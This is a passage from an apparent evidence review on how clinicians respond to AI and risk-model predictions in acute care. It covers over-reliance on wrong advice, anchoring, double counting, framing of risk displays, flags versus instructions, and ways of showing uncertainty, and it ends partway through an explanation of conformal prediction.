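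### Adding the clinician's opinion to the model

A hospital can also ask clinicians for their own prediction and use a formula to combine it with the model's. Nobody has to interpret a displayed score, so the result shows how much useful information clinicians have that the model lacks.

In *Comparing Machine Learning and Nurse Predictions for Hospital Admissions*, Nover, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied six emergency departments in New York's Mount Sinai system. At the end of triage, 574 nurses recorded whether they expected each patient to be admitted, across 46,912 visits. They correctly identified 64.8% of the patients who were admitted and 85.7% of those who weren't. The model did better on both measures. At a cut-off of 30%, it identified 70.8% of the admitted patients, and its published accuracy implies that it correctly identified 89% of those who weren't admitted.

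Combining the two did not improve accuracy. The model alone was right for about 86.7% of patients, and the combination for about 86.2%. Overall accuracy is a poor measure here because only about a fifth of patients were admitted, so predicting that no one would be admitted would have been right for about 80%.

The nurses' judgement was also already in the model, because its inputs included the severity level that the triage nurse had assigned and the text of her notes. Her yes or no could therefore add little. The formula for combining the votes was crude too. It predicted admission only if more than half the votes were for it, so if the nurse and the model had one vote each, a nurse could never add a patient whom the model had missed. A yes or no also leaves out how sure the nurse was. Nover and colleagues cite an earlier study in which nurses did better than a scoring tool when they were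 confident that a patient would be admitted. Their own result shows that this vote did not improve the prediction, but a nurse may still know useful things that the model doesn't include.

Haimovich, Erion-Barner and colleagues (2026), in *Improving End-of-Life Screening in the Emergency Department With Collaborative Artificial Intelligence*, tested a vaguer judgement. Doctors at one emergency department answered the "surprise question" about patients aged 65 and over, which asks whether they would be surprised if the patient died in the next six months. The researchers compared the answers with estimates of six-month risk from GEST, a model that uses the patient's record. Of the 3,479 patients with an answer, 13.3% died within six months.

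The doctors' answers identified 83.8% of the patients who died. In 1,000 such patients, they would also have wrongly flagged about 427 survivors, compared with about 334 for GEST at the same number of deaths identified. Adding the doctors' answers to GEST raised its AUROC only from 0.79 to 0.80. Calibration improved more, with the average error falling from about 4 percentage points to 1. But the researchers fitted the combined formula to these same patients, and refitting GEST alone might also have corrected much of its error.

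They also calculated that if doctors answered the question only for patients with an intermediate GEST score, as few as 5% of patients would need an answer. This is a sensible use of a moderate score, because doctors would give their opinion where it could change a referral. Nobody has shown that the plan works in practice, and doctors in the study answered for only 38% of eligible patients.

Clinicians probably add more to a simple model than to one that uses the whole record and the nurse's notes, because the simple model leaves out much more of what a doctor can see. Danny Wong and colleagues found that adding doctors' subjective assessments to a model with only a few inputs improved predictions of death after surgery. The doctors were not blinded, however, so their assessments may have drawn on other information about risk.

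### Language models as advisers

Language models usually suggest diagnoses instead of giving a risk, but the same three comparisons apply. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without a language model. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives their median score as 76% with the model and 74% without it. Access to the model barely raised their scores, even though the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

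One explanation was that doctors didn't know how to question the software. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues therefore gave 70 physicians the same cases with a customised version of GPT-4, which newer models have since overtaken. Some physicians saw its opinion before answering, and others answered first. The software could then show where its opinion and the physician's agreed, and criticise each diagnosis.

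Physicians who saw the software's opinion before answering scored 85%. Those who answered first with ordinary resources scored 75%, then 82% after seeing the software's opinion and revising their answers. The software alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from either group's score with the software. Some of the second group's improvement may have come from reconsidering their answers, but the first group did at least as well without a second look.

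Everett and colleagues credit the new design for the improvement over the earlier trial. Familiarity may also have contributed, since only 8% of their physicians had never used such software, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. The doctors did no better than the software in either trial.

### When the advice is wrong

These averages mix good predictions with bad ones. To measure over-reliance, researchers have to show clinicians predictions that the researchers know are wrong. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues did this in 2022 and early 2023. According to The Hospitalist, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states judged nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can't keep up with the body's needs. They had to decide whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD).

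*Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that a standard model with explanations raised clinicians' accuracy by 4.4 percentage points. A deliberately biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and adding explanations did not prevent the drop. An explanation can show which inputs led to a prediction, but a clinician still has to notice when those inputs are the wrong ones.

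*On the Limits of Selective AI Prediction* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) describes a further experiment by much the same team, with 259 clinicians. Each clinician judged three cases of acute respiratory failure without a model and then six with one. The model had made 135 predictions about 45 real patients, and the researchers picked out 28 that were nearly all wrong. One group of clinicians saw these predictions. The other group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of each one. The table covers only these 28 predictions.

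| | No model | Wrong predictions shown | Wrong predictions hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Diagnosed a condition the patient didn't have | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Missed a condition the patient had | 39% | 44% | 46% |

The 10-point loss in accuracy reflects only the effect of wrong predictions. On the other 107 predictions, the model was right 91% of the time. If it raised clinicians' accuracy on those by more than about 2.6 points, their overall accuracy would improve. The researchers did not focus on those predictions, so the experiment does not show whether the model makes clinicians more or less accurate overall.

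Hiding the bad predictions restored overall accuracy, but clinicians then missed more treatments than they had with no model, a relative increase of 35%. They had all confirmed beforehand that the message shown in place of a prediction expressed no opinion about the patient. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent.

Wrong predictions lowered the accuracy of nurse practitioners and physician assistants by 21 points and that of physicians by 6. The study was too small to test this difference properly, but research on mammograms, outside acute care, shows a similar pattern. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions, which built up their trust, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among the least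 experienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

Training may not prevent over-reliance either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had first taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations on six written cases, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half the physicians got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases, and they scored 14 points lower than the others after adjustment. If all of that loss came from the three altered cases, it averaged about 28 points per altered case.

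That trial shows that physicians can make errors by following flawed advice, even when they are free to ignore it and have learned that it may be wrong. Because every group used ChatGPT and had taken the course, the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than no advice or whether the course helped.

But clinicians don't follow bad advice blindly. In the larger sepsis experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues gave critical care physicians treatment recommendations for six complex decisions of a type the software was known to handle badly. Always following the software would have produced the best choice in 31.8% of decisions. Physicians who saw its plain recommendation made the best choice in 56.3%, so they evidently recognised much of the bad advice or improved on it. All the physicians received some kind of advice, so the experiment can't show whether they would have done better without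 any.

### Pulled towards the number

Anchoring, the pull of a first number or opinion on later judgements, has the most direct support. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), participants shifted towards the software's predictions whether or not the software was accurate. Time pressure made the shift larger, and more experienced participants relied on the software less. The experiment was not in acute care, but the effect of time pressure is worrying because an emergency doctor often has less time than someone filling in a survey.

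A clinician who learns something from a good model should shift her judgement towards its prediction. One way to tell this learning from anchoring is to vary whether clinicians see the prediction before or after forming their own opinion. A clinician who weighs all the evidence properly should reach the same conclusion either way.

Everett and colleagues found no clear difference in total scores between physicians who saw the software first and those who saw it second. But those who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. The software was better than the physicians on average, so its influence would have helped them. The Brisbane researchers advise keeping a suggested diagnosis off the screen until a clinician has examined the patient. The delay protects against bad suggestions, but this finding suggests it may also reduce the benefit of good ones.

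### Agreement and dismissal

A score that agrees with a clinician can make her more confident without making her more accurate. The evidence for this is mostly self-reported, such as the intensive care fellows' accounts of scores confirming their plans. In Everett and colleagues' trial, more than 95% of physicians said the software's recommendations had increased their confidence in their list of diagnoses. Yet among physicians who saw the recommendations after making their own assessment, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases, stayed the same in 83 and fell in 12. Misplaced confidence could matter most on a ward, where a doctor who feels sure may stop looking for other explanations.

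Clinicians also dismiss predictions they disagree with. The anaesthesiologists in Palla and colleagues' study doubted the model when its prediction, or the features behind it, didn't match their own judgement. Dismissal would explain why physicians in the 2024 language-model trial gained so little from software that scored far higher than they did, although some may never have got a useful answer from it.

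The sepsis physicians, by contrast, were often right to dismiss the advice. Telling clinicians to trust a score more, or less, would therefore reduce one kind of error and increase the other. Clinicians need to know which kinds of patient the model gets wrong, but most hospitals have not given them this information.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Double counting happens when a clinician treats a score as new evidence although the model used findings that she had already considered. Suppose 10% of the patients on a ward deteriorate, which is odds of 1:9. A doctor notices a patient's fast breathing and falling blood pressure and puts his risk at 40%, or odds of 2:3. The screen also shows 40%. If the model had used entirely separate evidence, she could combine the two like this:

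combined odds = her odds × the model's odds ÷ the usual odds

That gives odds of (2/3 × 2/3) ÷ (1/9), or 4, which is a risk of 80%. But if the model used the same breathing rate and blood pressure that she did, she has learned nothing new and should stay at 40%. Usually the evidence partly overlaps, so the right answer is between 40% and 80%, but she can't work out where from the display.

A clinician may also count her own opinion twice when the software's output is partly based on it. In the first Epic sepsis model, her antibiotic order could contribute to the score she saw. At Mount Sinai, any prediction a nurse saw would have been based partly on her own severity rating. In Everett and colleagues' trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the software before it gave its opinion. The researchers checked 29 cases from this group and 29 from the group where the software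 answered first. The software's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician answered first, and in 3% when the software did. The software was instructed to disregard the physician's answers, but they sometimes influenced it anyway.

These studies show that clinicians could double count, but none measured whether they do. AUROC is a poor way to detect it, because double counting tends to push high estimates higher and low ones lower while leaving most patients in the same order. ORACLE's five-point answers can't show it either. Researchers would have to ask clinicians for a percentage before and after they see a score that agrees with them, then check whether the second set of percentages is too extreme.

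## Does the way a prediction is framed change the decision?

A 10% risk of death and a 90% chance of survival are the same prediction, so a clinician who acts differently on them is responding to the wording. Framing means the wording, labels, colours and comparisons that software uses to present a given prediction. A clean test would change only the presentation, but in many experiments the new format also adds or removes information. Experiments also differ in what they measure, which matters because a frame can change a clinician's estimate of a risk without changing what she does for the patient.

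### Survival or death

Research on how framing affects doctors goes back to *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982). Its 1,153 participants, including 424 physicians, imagined they had lung cancer and chose between surgery and radiation. According to *Flipping Patients and Frames*, the figures gave surgery a clear advantage over five years but a slightly larger immediate risk. People who read the figures as chances of living found surgery much more attractive than those who read them as chances of dying. This was true of physicians as well as patients and students.

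Suppose 90 of 100 patients survive surgery and all 100 survive radiation. The difference looks small when described as 90 survivors versus 100, but when described as ten deaths versus none, it looks like the difference between a dangerous treatment and a safe one. But the physicians were choosing treatment for themselves, using summary figures. A doctor treating someone else can examine the patient and may have formed a view before seeing any numbers.

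*Comparison of the accuracy of residents, senior physicians and surrogate decision-makers* partly tests this in intensive care. Doctors and surrogates (people who make decisions for a patient who can't) estimated the patient's chance of surviving the hospital stay or of dying during it. The table gives the AUROC of their estimates.

| | Asked about survival | Asked about death |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | 0.69 | 0.56 |
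| Residents | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Intensive care fellows | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Senior intensive care doctors | 0.85 | 0.79 |

The doctors ranked patients about equally well under both wordings, while surrogates asked to estimate the chance of death did no better than guessing. The surrogates' two figures are imprecise, so chance could explain the gap. AUROC measures only ranking, so it would also miss the most obvious framing effect. It would not change if the word "die" led every doctor to raise every estimate of risk by ten percentage points. The study also varied the wording of the question people answered, so it did not test how a hospital's wording of a prediction affects the people who read it.

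Other evidence from acute care is thin. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care; a scoping review* found only three studies that reported on framing. Its most specific result is that one team saw signs of framing in 5 of 10 interviews. Most displayed scores give the chance of a bad outcome, but the San Francisco notice about overnight checks gave the chance of a good one, normal vital signs. The trial compared the notice only with usual care, so it is not known whether doctors would have cancelled as many checks if the notice had given a small chance of abnormal vital signs instead of a large chance of normal ones.

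### A forecast in months or a comparison with other patients

Software can present a patient's risk in absolute terms or relative to other patients. Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues tested both in a randomised vignette study, *The Impact of Machine Learning Mortality Risk Prediction on Clinician Prognostic Accuracy* (2025). The participants were 51 American oncologists, who read about three invented patients with advanced lung cancer. The setting was not acute care, and the oncologists did not have to decide anything within hours.

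The oncologists estimated each patient's life expectancy in months. They also said whether they would discuss the patient's wishes for future treatment (advance care planning) and whether they would refer the patient to palliative care specialists, who aim to relieve symptoms and improve quality of life. They then read the same case with one extra sentence from a hypothetical algorithm and answered again. The sentence gave a range of months, a comparison with the doctor's other patients ("in comparison to your entire panel, she has an intermediate prognosis"), or both. Each oncologist saw each version once, and the researchers randomised which version went with which patient.

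An estimate counted as accurate if it was within a third of a reference figure. The researchers took that figure from a published prognostic index and adjusted it for newer treatments.

| Sentence from the algorithm | Accurate estimates | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.9% | |
| Comparison only | 56.8% | 2.0 |
| Months only | 82.3% | 27.4 |
| Months and comparison | 88.2% | 33.4 |
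| All versions together | 75.8% | 20.9 |

The forecast in months clearly improved the estimates, but the comparison alone did not. Adding the comparison to the forecast in months produced only three additional accurate answers out of 51, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The comparison alone also serves as a rough control for rereading. Oncologists who saw it also read the case twice, so rereading explains little of the improvement with the other versions.

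But the test favoured the forecast in months. The algorithm was always right, so an oncologist could give an accurate answer by copying it. When the reference figure was 21 months, the algorithm gave 18 to 24, and any answer from 14 to 28 counted as accurate. The comparison gave no figure in months, so the oncologist had to know how long her typical patient lived to turn "intermediate" into a life expectancy. The study therefore shows that doctors accept an absolute forecast when asked to give one, but it is not a fair test of how useful comparisons are. A nurse deciding whom to see first needs a ranking, and in the Swedish ambulance trial, dispatchers chose slightly better when the screen marked the patient with the higher score.

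The same difficulty arises in acute care with an index such as eCARTv5, which looks like a probability but works more like a ranking. In the larger sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, the software labelled a recommended treatment as having a "low risk of mortality (compared to other treatments)". Of the 158 physicians who left comments, five wanted to know what the risk was relative to, and five asked for more precise numbers. These were reasonable questions, because the safest of several treatments can still leave a very sick patient with a high risk of death.

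### Better forecasts, the same decisions

The oncologists rarely changed their decisions after seeing the algorithm's sentence. They changed about two of 153 recommendations on advance care planning (1.3%) and about one of 153 on palliative referral (0.7%). The results were similar for all three versions of the sentence.

Parikh and colleagues suggest that the oncologists may have anchored on the decisions they had just made, and that the new forecast may not have moved the risk across the threshold at which they would decide differently. In that case, the threshold model would predict no change in their decisions. A doctor who refers everyone she expects to live for less than two years has no reason to change her decision when her estimate is corrected from 12 months to 21.

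An even simpler explanation is that guidelines recommend advance care planning and palliative referral for all three patients, whatever their life expectancy, so an oncologist who followed them had no reason to respond to the forecast. For the patient with the poorest outlook, 98% of oncologists already recommended planning and 94% recommended referral. The patient with the best outlook left more room for change, since only 43% would refer her. But her forecast was 30 to 40 months, which would hardly persuade a doctor who reserves referral for patients close to death.

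The study is therefore a weak test of whether framing can change a decision that should depend on risk. It does show that a hospital can't judge a display only by how accurate clinicians' estimates are. The oncologists named the algorithm as the main influence on their forecast in only a fifth of cases, and some may have been repeating a number they did not intend to use.

### Numbers, words and colours

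Clinicians often ask for colours. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* reviews studies of what hospital staff want, and several of those studies recommend colour coding for the level of risk. One participant said red showed where to look first. Another was confused by a display where the red item was not at the top, and asked whether the colour and the number gave different information. Outside acute care, *The Value of Clinical Prediction Models in General Practice* reports that some GPs and people with depression preferred "low", "medium" and "high" to percentages. One participant thought people "glaze over" when they hear numbers. These preferences don't show which format leads to better decisions.

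Showing a risk as a colour or a word discards information. With the bands that RWJBarnabas used, scores of 31 and 59 were both yellow, while 59 and 60 had different colours although the risks are almost the same. This can mislead doctors unless the boundary between two colours is also the point at which the right action changes. In the earlier example of the threshold model, a doctor should test a patient whose risk is 6%, but she might not if the software showed everything below 10% in green. A risk described as "low" could also be high enough to justify testing, since the calculated threshold for testing a patient with possible acute coronary syndrome was only 2%.

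Developers don't always choose the boundaries between risk categories with treatment in mind. *When performance is not enough* describes a dashboard that showed the risk of infection over the next 90 days as a score on a graph, with a traffic light for low, medium or high risk. The researchers calculated the boundaries from the model's predictions in a separate set of patients. They asked physicians to estimate the risk before and after seeing the dashboard. The dashboard also listed the features behind the prediction, so any change in the estimates could have come from the score, the traffic light or the list.

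In the Swedish ambulance trial, dispatchers followed orange marks almost as often as red ones, so the colours may have had little effect beyond drawing attention to a patient. But the red and orange marks appeared on different cases. To isolate the effect of format, researchers would have to show different clinicians the same patient with the same risk, displayed as a number for some, a word for others and a colour for the rest.

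### "Patient-level" predictions

A label can also change how relevant a prediction seems. Hussain, Lam and colleagues (2024) studied this by accident, again outside acute care, in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*. They asked 32 physicians to choose between two treatments, "red" and "blue", for 12 versions of a male patient with multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow. The physicians first saw the results of a simulated trial in which patients given red survived longer without their cancer progressing. They then saw a simulated model's predictions for the patient they were treating. The screen labelled the trial "Population Level" and the model "Patient Level".

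In one version, the man would have qualified for the trial, but the model predicted that red would offer no survival benefit and have similar side effects. Of the 32 physicians, 21 (66%) switched to blue. When the model also predicted worse side effects from red, 28 (88%) switched. They switched before learning anything about how the developers had trained or tested the model, and became less confident in their choice as they did so.

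In another version, the man had kidney disease and would not have qualified for the trial. After seeing the model's predictions, 23 physicians switched to blue. They then learned that the model's training data had not included patients like him. Only three changed their choice again, although the physicians' confidence fell.

The label "patient level" exaggerates a real difference. A trial result is an average over everyone in the trial, while a model's prediction is an average over patients who share the characteristics the model uses. The prediction may describe this man better if those characteristics matter. But the trial assigned treatments at random, whereas a model trained on ordinary records often can't separate a treatment's effect from doctors' reasons for choosing it. A physician who reads "patient level" as "about my patient, and therefore better" overlooks that weakness. One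 interviewed physician said, "I'm assuming the model is taking something specific about the patient into account".

Hussain and colleagues suggest the labels may have primed the physicians to see the model as more relevant. They cannot confirm this, because every physician saw the same labels. The physicians may also have switched because the predictions were newer information, or because they thought a model was better suited to the man than a trial. All the physicians were under 41, and 29 were still in training. They had to choose a treatment each time and could not wait or ask for another test.

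A hospital could easily test whether the label changes decisions, because the same estimate can often be presented either as the outcome among similar patients or as a personal prediction. For example, the sepsis software based its recommendations on the deaths among 100 similar patients and included this explanation in its panel, but another developer could present the same figure as a personal prediction.

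### A flag or an instruction

The strongest evidence that framing changes what clinicians do comes from an experiment on mental health emergencies. Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, gave 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis hotline, each about a man in crisis. For each call, participants had to either send medical help or call the police, and they were told to call the police only if the man might turn violent. A wrong choice could be serious either way, since a violent patient can hurt an ambulance crew and the police can hurt a patient who poses no danger.

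The researchers randomly varied whether a summary described the man as white or African-American, and whether it mentioned that he was Muslim. Some participants had no software, and the others got advice from one of two versions of a language model. One version was unbiased. The researchers had trained the other, with only 2,000 short example sentences, to suggest calling the police more often for African-American and Muslim men.

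The advice was worded as either an instruction or a flag. With the instruction, participants read that the model thought they should call for police help or for medical help. With the flag, they read that the model had flagged the call for risk of violence. No flag appeared if the model detected no such risk.

Adam and colleagues report odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 1.5 means the odds of calling the police were 50% higher. If clinicians called the police for 30% of white men, an odds ratio of 1.54 would mean they called for about 40% of African-American men.

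| Clinicians' odds of calling the police | No software | Biased instruction | Biased flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| African-American compared with white | 0.84 | 1.54 | 1.12 |
| Muslim compared with no religion mentioned | 0.85 | 1.49 | 0.79 |
| Model suggested police compared with medical help | | 2.82 | 0.87 |

Without software, the clinicians showed no clear bias. They called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men when given biased instructions, but not when given biased flags. The non-experts showed the same pattern, so clinical experience gave little protection. The racial gap alone is inconclusive, because the results are imprecise enough that 1.54 and 1.12 could differ by chance. The last row shows much more clearly that clinicians followed the biased model's instructions but, as a group, did not follow its flags.

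Clinicians did respond to the unbiased model's flags, with an odds ratio of 1.57, compared with 2.74 for its instructions. This matters because a flag that clinicians always ignored would be safe but useless. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model called for the police so often that clinicians stopped finding its flags reasonable. These results are encouraging, but the evidence that clinicians could tell good flags from bad ones is borderline, and the non-experts ignored both.

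The two styles also differed in how many messages participants saw. Participants given instructions got a message for every call, including those where the model favoured medical help, while participants given flags got no message for those calls. The summaries also stated race and religion openly, which may have made participants more careful. Clinicians who were fair without software might not be if the cue were subtler, such as a name or an accent.

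Adam and colleagues compare the flags with risk scores, which also describe a danger without naming an action. The comparison fits a score for deterioration or death well, but fits less well when the predicted outcome is itself a treatment. For example, a display that shows a high chance that a patient will need a breathing tube is a description, but a doctor can easily read it as advice to insert one.

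### One recommendation or several options

The larger sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, which ran from October to December 2025, tested whether looser advice is safer than instructions in intensive care and found the opposite. Each of the 228 critical care physicians decided how to treat four to six patients with sepsis for the next four hours. They chose from 14 to 16 plans per patient, each combining a fluid decision with a vasopressor decision. Five sepsis experts had already rated every plan on a seven-point scale, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that patient.

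The software estimated mortality under each plan from similar past patients, although some intensive care doctors consider mortality the wrong outcome to predict. Each physician got advice in one of three formats. The first recommended the plan with the lowest estimated mortality, the second listed two or three plans to consider, and the third listed one to three plans to avoid. Each physician got no advice for one randomly chosen patient, so the experiment allows a comparison with unaided decisions.

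The researchers chose complex cases. In the records of 6,928 other patients, the software's recommendations had looked better overall than the treatments doctors gave. That advantage disappeared when the plausible treatments varied widely or when several organ systems had abnormal results.

| | Optimal choices by physicians | Optimal choices if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
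| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |
| No advice | 47.1% | |

Physicians shown a single recommendation made clearly better choices than those shown options to avoid. No format differed significantly from no advice. The single recommendation came closest, but its lead shrank in the researchers' preplanned analysis, which used all seven points of the experts' scale. These results do not show that the recommendation improved care. More surprisingly, such poor advice did no measurable harm.

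### Adapting poor advice

Most researchers who study advice from software ask whether clinicians accept or ignore it. In their study of intensive care fellows, Sivaraman and colleagues argued that this is too narrow, because information can advance a doctor's thinking even if she doesn't adopt it. In the larger experiment, they measured this by placing the treatment plans on a grid, with fluid along one side and vasopressors along the other. A plan was "adjacent" to the software's if it matched on one side and was one step away on the other.

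Suppose the software recommends up to a litre of fluid and no vasopressor. A physician who gives the same fluid and adds one vasopressor has chosen an adjacent plan, while one who gives a diuretic and several vasopressors has chosen a very different one.

| Share of decisions | No advice | One recommended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly the software's plan | 8.0% | 26.8% |
| Adjacent plan, when the advice was good | 48.7% | 21.3% |
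| Adjacent plan, when the advice was poor | 25.5% | 38.8% |

Physicians moved away from the adjacent plans when the advice was good and seem to have moved towards them when it was poor, although chance alone could explain the increase with poor advice. The difference between the two shifts is well beyond chance. When the advice was poor, adjacent plans were also far more likely to be optimal than plans further away. Physicians tended to accept the software's advice about fluid and change its advice about vasopressors.

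One of the six patients, Margaret, was a 63-year-old woman with a kidney infection. She had very low blood pressure after a litre of fluid, and faint crackles in her lungs. Physicians could choose a conditional plan, in which they would give a vasopressor only if her blood pressure did not respond to fluid. The software could not suggest conditional plans, which were not on its list of treatments, yet the share of physicians who chose one was 24 percentage points higher with its recommendation than without advice. This result comes from a single patient, but it is a rare sign that advice can prompt doctors to find out more before committing to a treatment.

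The looser formats did not have this effect. Physicians shown options to consider moved towards the listed plans about as much when the plans were poor as when they were good. Physicians shown options to avoid chose good plans less often when the software wrongly warned against them (4.1% of the time instead of 15.5%). One physician found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence", and 23 would have preferred to see what to do instead of what not to do.

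Sivaraman and colleagues think that a single recommendation is simple enough to leave doctors time to think about the patient, and that disagreeing with it makes them reassess the case. One physician spent longer on a case after feeling that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". But only seven physicians wrote that the software had made them think harder, five of them in the single-recommendation group. The researchers also decided to analyse adjacent plans only after collecting the data. Adapting advice helps only when a better plan is close to the poor one, as it was in these cases. If the software had been wrong about both fluid and vasopressors, a doctor who moved one step from its plan could still have chosen badly.

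### Whether the two experiments conflict

Adam and colleagues found that participants adopted a model's errors when its output was worded as an instruction, but not when it was presented as a flag. Sivaraman and colleagues found that the most direct advice led to the best decisions. These results are compatible because the experiments compared different things. All three formats in the Sivaraman sepsis study told physicians what to do, consider or avoid, and none simply described the patient's risk. The formats also showed different amounts of information, so the study did not isolate the effect of framing.

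In both experiments, naming an action made people more likely to choose it, whether or not it was right. The sepsis physicians chose the software's exact plan more than three times as often when they saw it, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the plan was poor. The hotline clinicians followed biased and unbiased instructions almost equally.

How clinicians acted on the advice depended partly on the choices the task gave them. A sepsis physician who partly agreed with the software could change the vasopressor and keep the fluid. A hotline clinician could only send medical help or call the police, so anyone who did not fully reject a bad instruction had to follow it.

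Expertise also differed. Of the sepsis physicians, 78% rated themselves as experts in treating the condition, and 92% had worked in intensive care for more than five years. The hotline clinicians worked in hospitals, where few would have had to decide whether to send the police to someone's home, and it is harder for people to correct flawed advice about a decision they rarely make.

The kind of error may matter most. A doctor can check a poor fluid recommendation against the patient in front of her, who may have wet lungs or no urine output. Bias like the hotline model's can be invisible in any single case. A suggestion to call the police for one agitated man may look reasonable, and the bias becomes apparent only when someone compares many calls and finds that the model treats similar white men differently. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* similarly distinguishes occasional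 mistakes from systematic bias. It adds that clinicians may be especially willing to accept software's advice, because people tend to trust software on tasks they consider objective, such as diagnosis.

A nurse responding to a ward alert often faces a choice closer to the one in the hotline experiment, since she either calls the rapid response team or doesn't. If the score underestimates risk in one group of patients, she can't tell from a single bedside. The hotline experiment is therefore the better guide for ward alerts, and its results favour describing the risk over naming the action. For a specialist adjusting several treatments at once, the sepsis experiment suggests that one clear recommendation can be a useful starting point even when it is wrong. Neither experiment tested both styles on both kinds of decision. A hospital that removes an instruction may also lose some of the responses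 it wanted, since clinicians followed even the unbiased flags less than the unbiased instructions.

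## Does showing the uncertainty of a prediction help?

Most of the displays described so far show a number, a colour or an instruction, but not how precise the underlying estimate is. Showing the precision might help a clinician decide whether to find out more before acting. But people use "uncertain" both for a risk near 50% and for a risk that the software can't estimate precisely, and the two call for different next steps.

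Suppose software estimates a patient's risk from the outcomes of similar earlier patients. For a man with pneumonia, it finds 10,000 such patients, 5,000 of whom had the outcome, so it estimates his risk at 50%, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 51%. For a woman with a rare blood disease, it finds only ten, one of whom had the outcome, so it estimates her risk at 10%, with an interval of 2% to 40%. The man's 50% is a reliable estimate, even though nobody can say whether he will have the outcome, while the woman's 10% is little better than a guess.

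In the earlier example of the threshold model, a doctor should do nothing if the risk is below about 3%, test if it is between about 3% and 39%, and treat at once if it is higher. The man's whole interval is above 39%, so his doctor should treat him without waiting for the test. The woman's interval runs from below 3% to above 39%, so it is consistent with all three choices. A doctor who saw the man as the uncertain patient and the woman as low-risk would probably test him and send her home, and both would be mistakes.

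If the doctor has to choose immediately, only the average of the possible risks matters in the threshold model, so an average of 10% calls for the test whether the interval is wide or narrow. The interval matters when something quick could narrow it. Suppose 100 patients each have a displayed risk of 10% because nobody has measured their lactate, and the result would put 80 of them at 2% and the other 20 at 42%. Without lactate, the doctor gives all 100 the main test, for a total benefit of 62 units. If she measures lactate first, she leaves the 80 alone and treats the 20 at once, for 72 units before subtracting any harm from the measurement. The gain is about equal to the benefit of treating one more sick patient.

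### What more data about the patient can reduce

Some uncertainty shrinks when clinicians learn more about the patient, for instance by measuring lactate or listening to the heart. Some remains however much they measure, because the outcome depends on events that haven't happened yet, such as a clot breaking loose tomorrow. In *Risk and Uncertainty Communication in Deployed AI-based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Gray, Page and colleagues use the standard terms "epistemic uncertainty" for a lack of knowledge and "aleatory uncertainty" for natural variation among patients. They add the model itself as a third source. Another team with the same records could make different choices and build a model that gives the same patient a different risk.

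Testing may still be useful when the interval is narrow, because a more accurate test than the one in the example might split the man's group into patients at 90% risk and patients at 10% risk.

A wide interval also doesn't prove that a test would help. The woman's interval is wide because the software found only ten similar patients. Measuring her lactate wouldn't add any, and if the software then matched on lactate too, it would probably find fewer. Her doctor should put the number aside and rely on an examination and on what specialists know about the disease. If the interval were wide because her lactate was missing, the doctor should measure it. The two intervals would look the same on a screen, so a useful display also has to show why an interval is wide.

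### How software calculates a range

The simplest method is to count similar patients. The software in the study of intensive care fellows used 100 similar patients for each risk, so a displayed 50% meant roughly 40% to 60%. If a model is made of many decision trees, software can show how much their estimates differ. If the estimates average 30% and typically differ from that by 25 percentage points, the software shows 5% to 55%. When test results are missing, software can recalculate the risk many times with different plausible values and show how much it varies. None of these methods covers every source of error. Trees trained on the same flawed records can all give nearly the same wrong estimate.

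A tool can show the uncertainty of a prediction as an interval next to the number, as a shaded band around a line showing risk over time, or as a word such as "unsure". Few tools show any of these. Gray and colleagues reviewed 130 papers on tools that were in clinical use, had been tested in practice or were open to the public, many of them outside acute care. In 68 of these, the tool gave a bare probability, such as 70%. Six papers put a confidence interval around a probability or score. Only one paper tested how a tool's "unsure" answers affected results, by checking whether they reduced missed cases.

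Some tools don't make clear what their percentages refer to. One tool in the review displays a result such as "30.9%" for sleep apnoea. Gray and colleagues point out that this could mean that 31% of similar patients have the condition or that the patient has it on 31% of nights.

### What conformal prediction guarantees

Conformal prediction gives a range with a mathematical guarantee. Suppose a hospital has 99 past patients whose records it did not use to train its sepsis model. For each patient, it calculates an error, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to what actually happened. If the model gave a patient an 80% risk of sepsis and she had sepsis, the error is 0.2. The hospital ranks the 99 errors and takes the 90th smallest, which might be 0.7.

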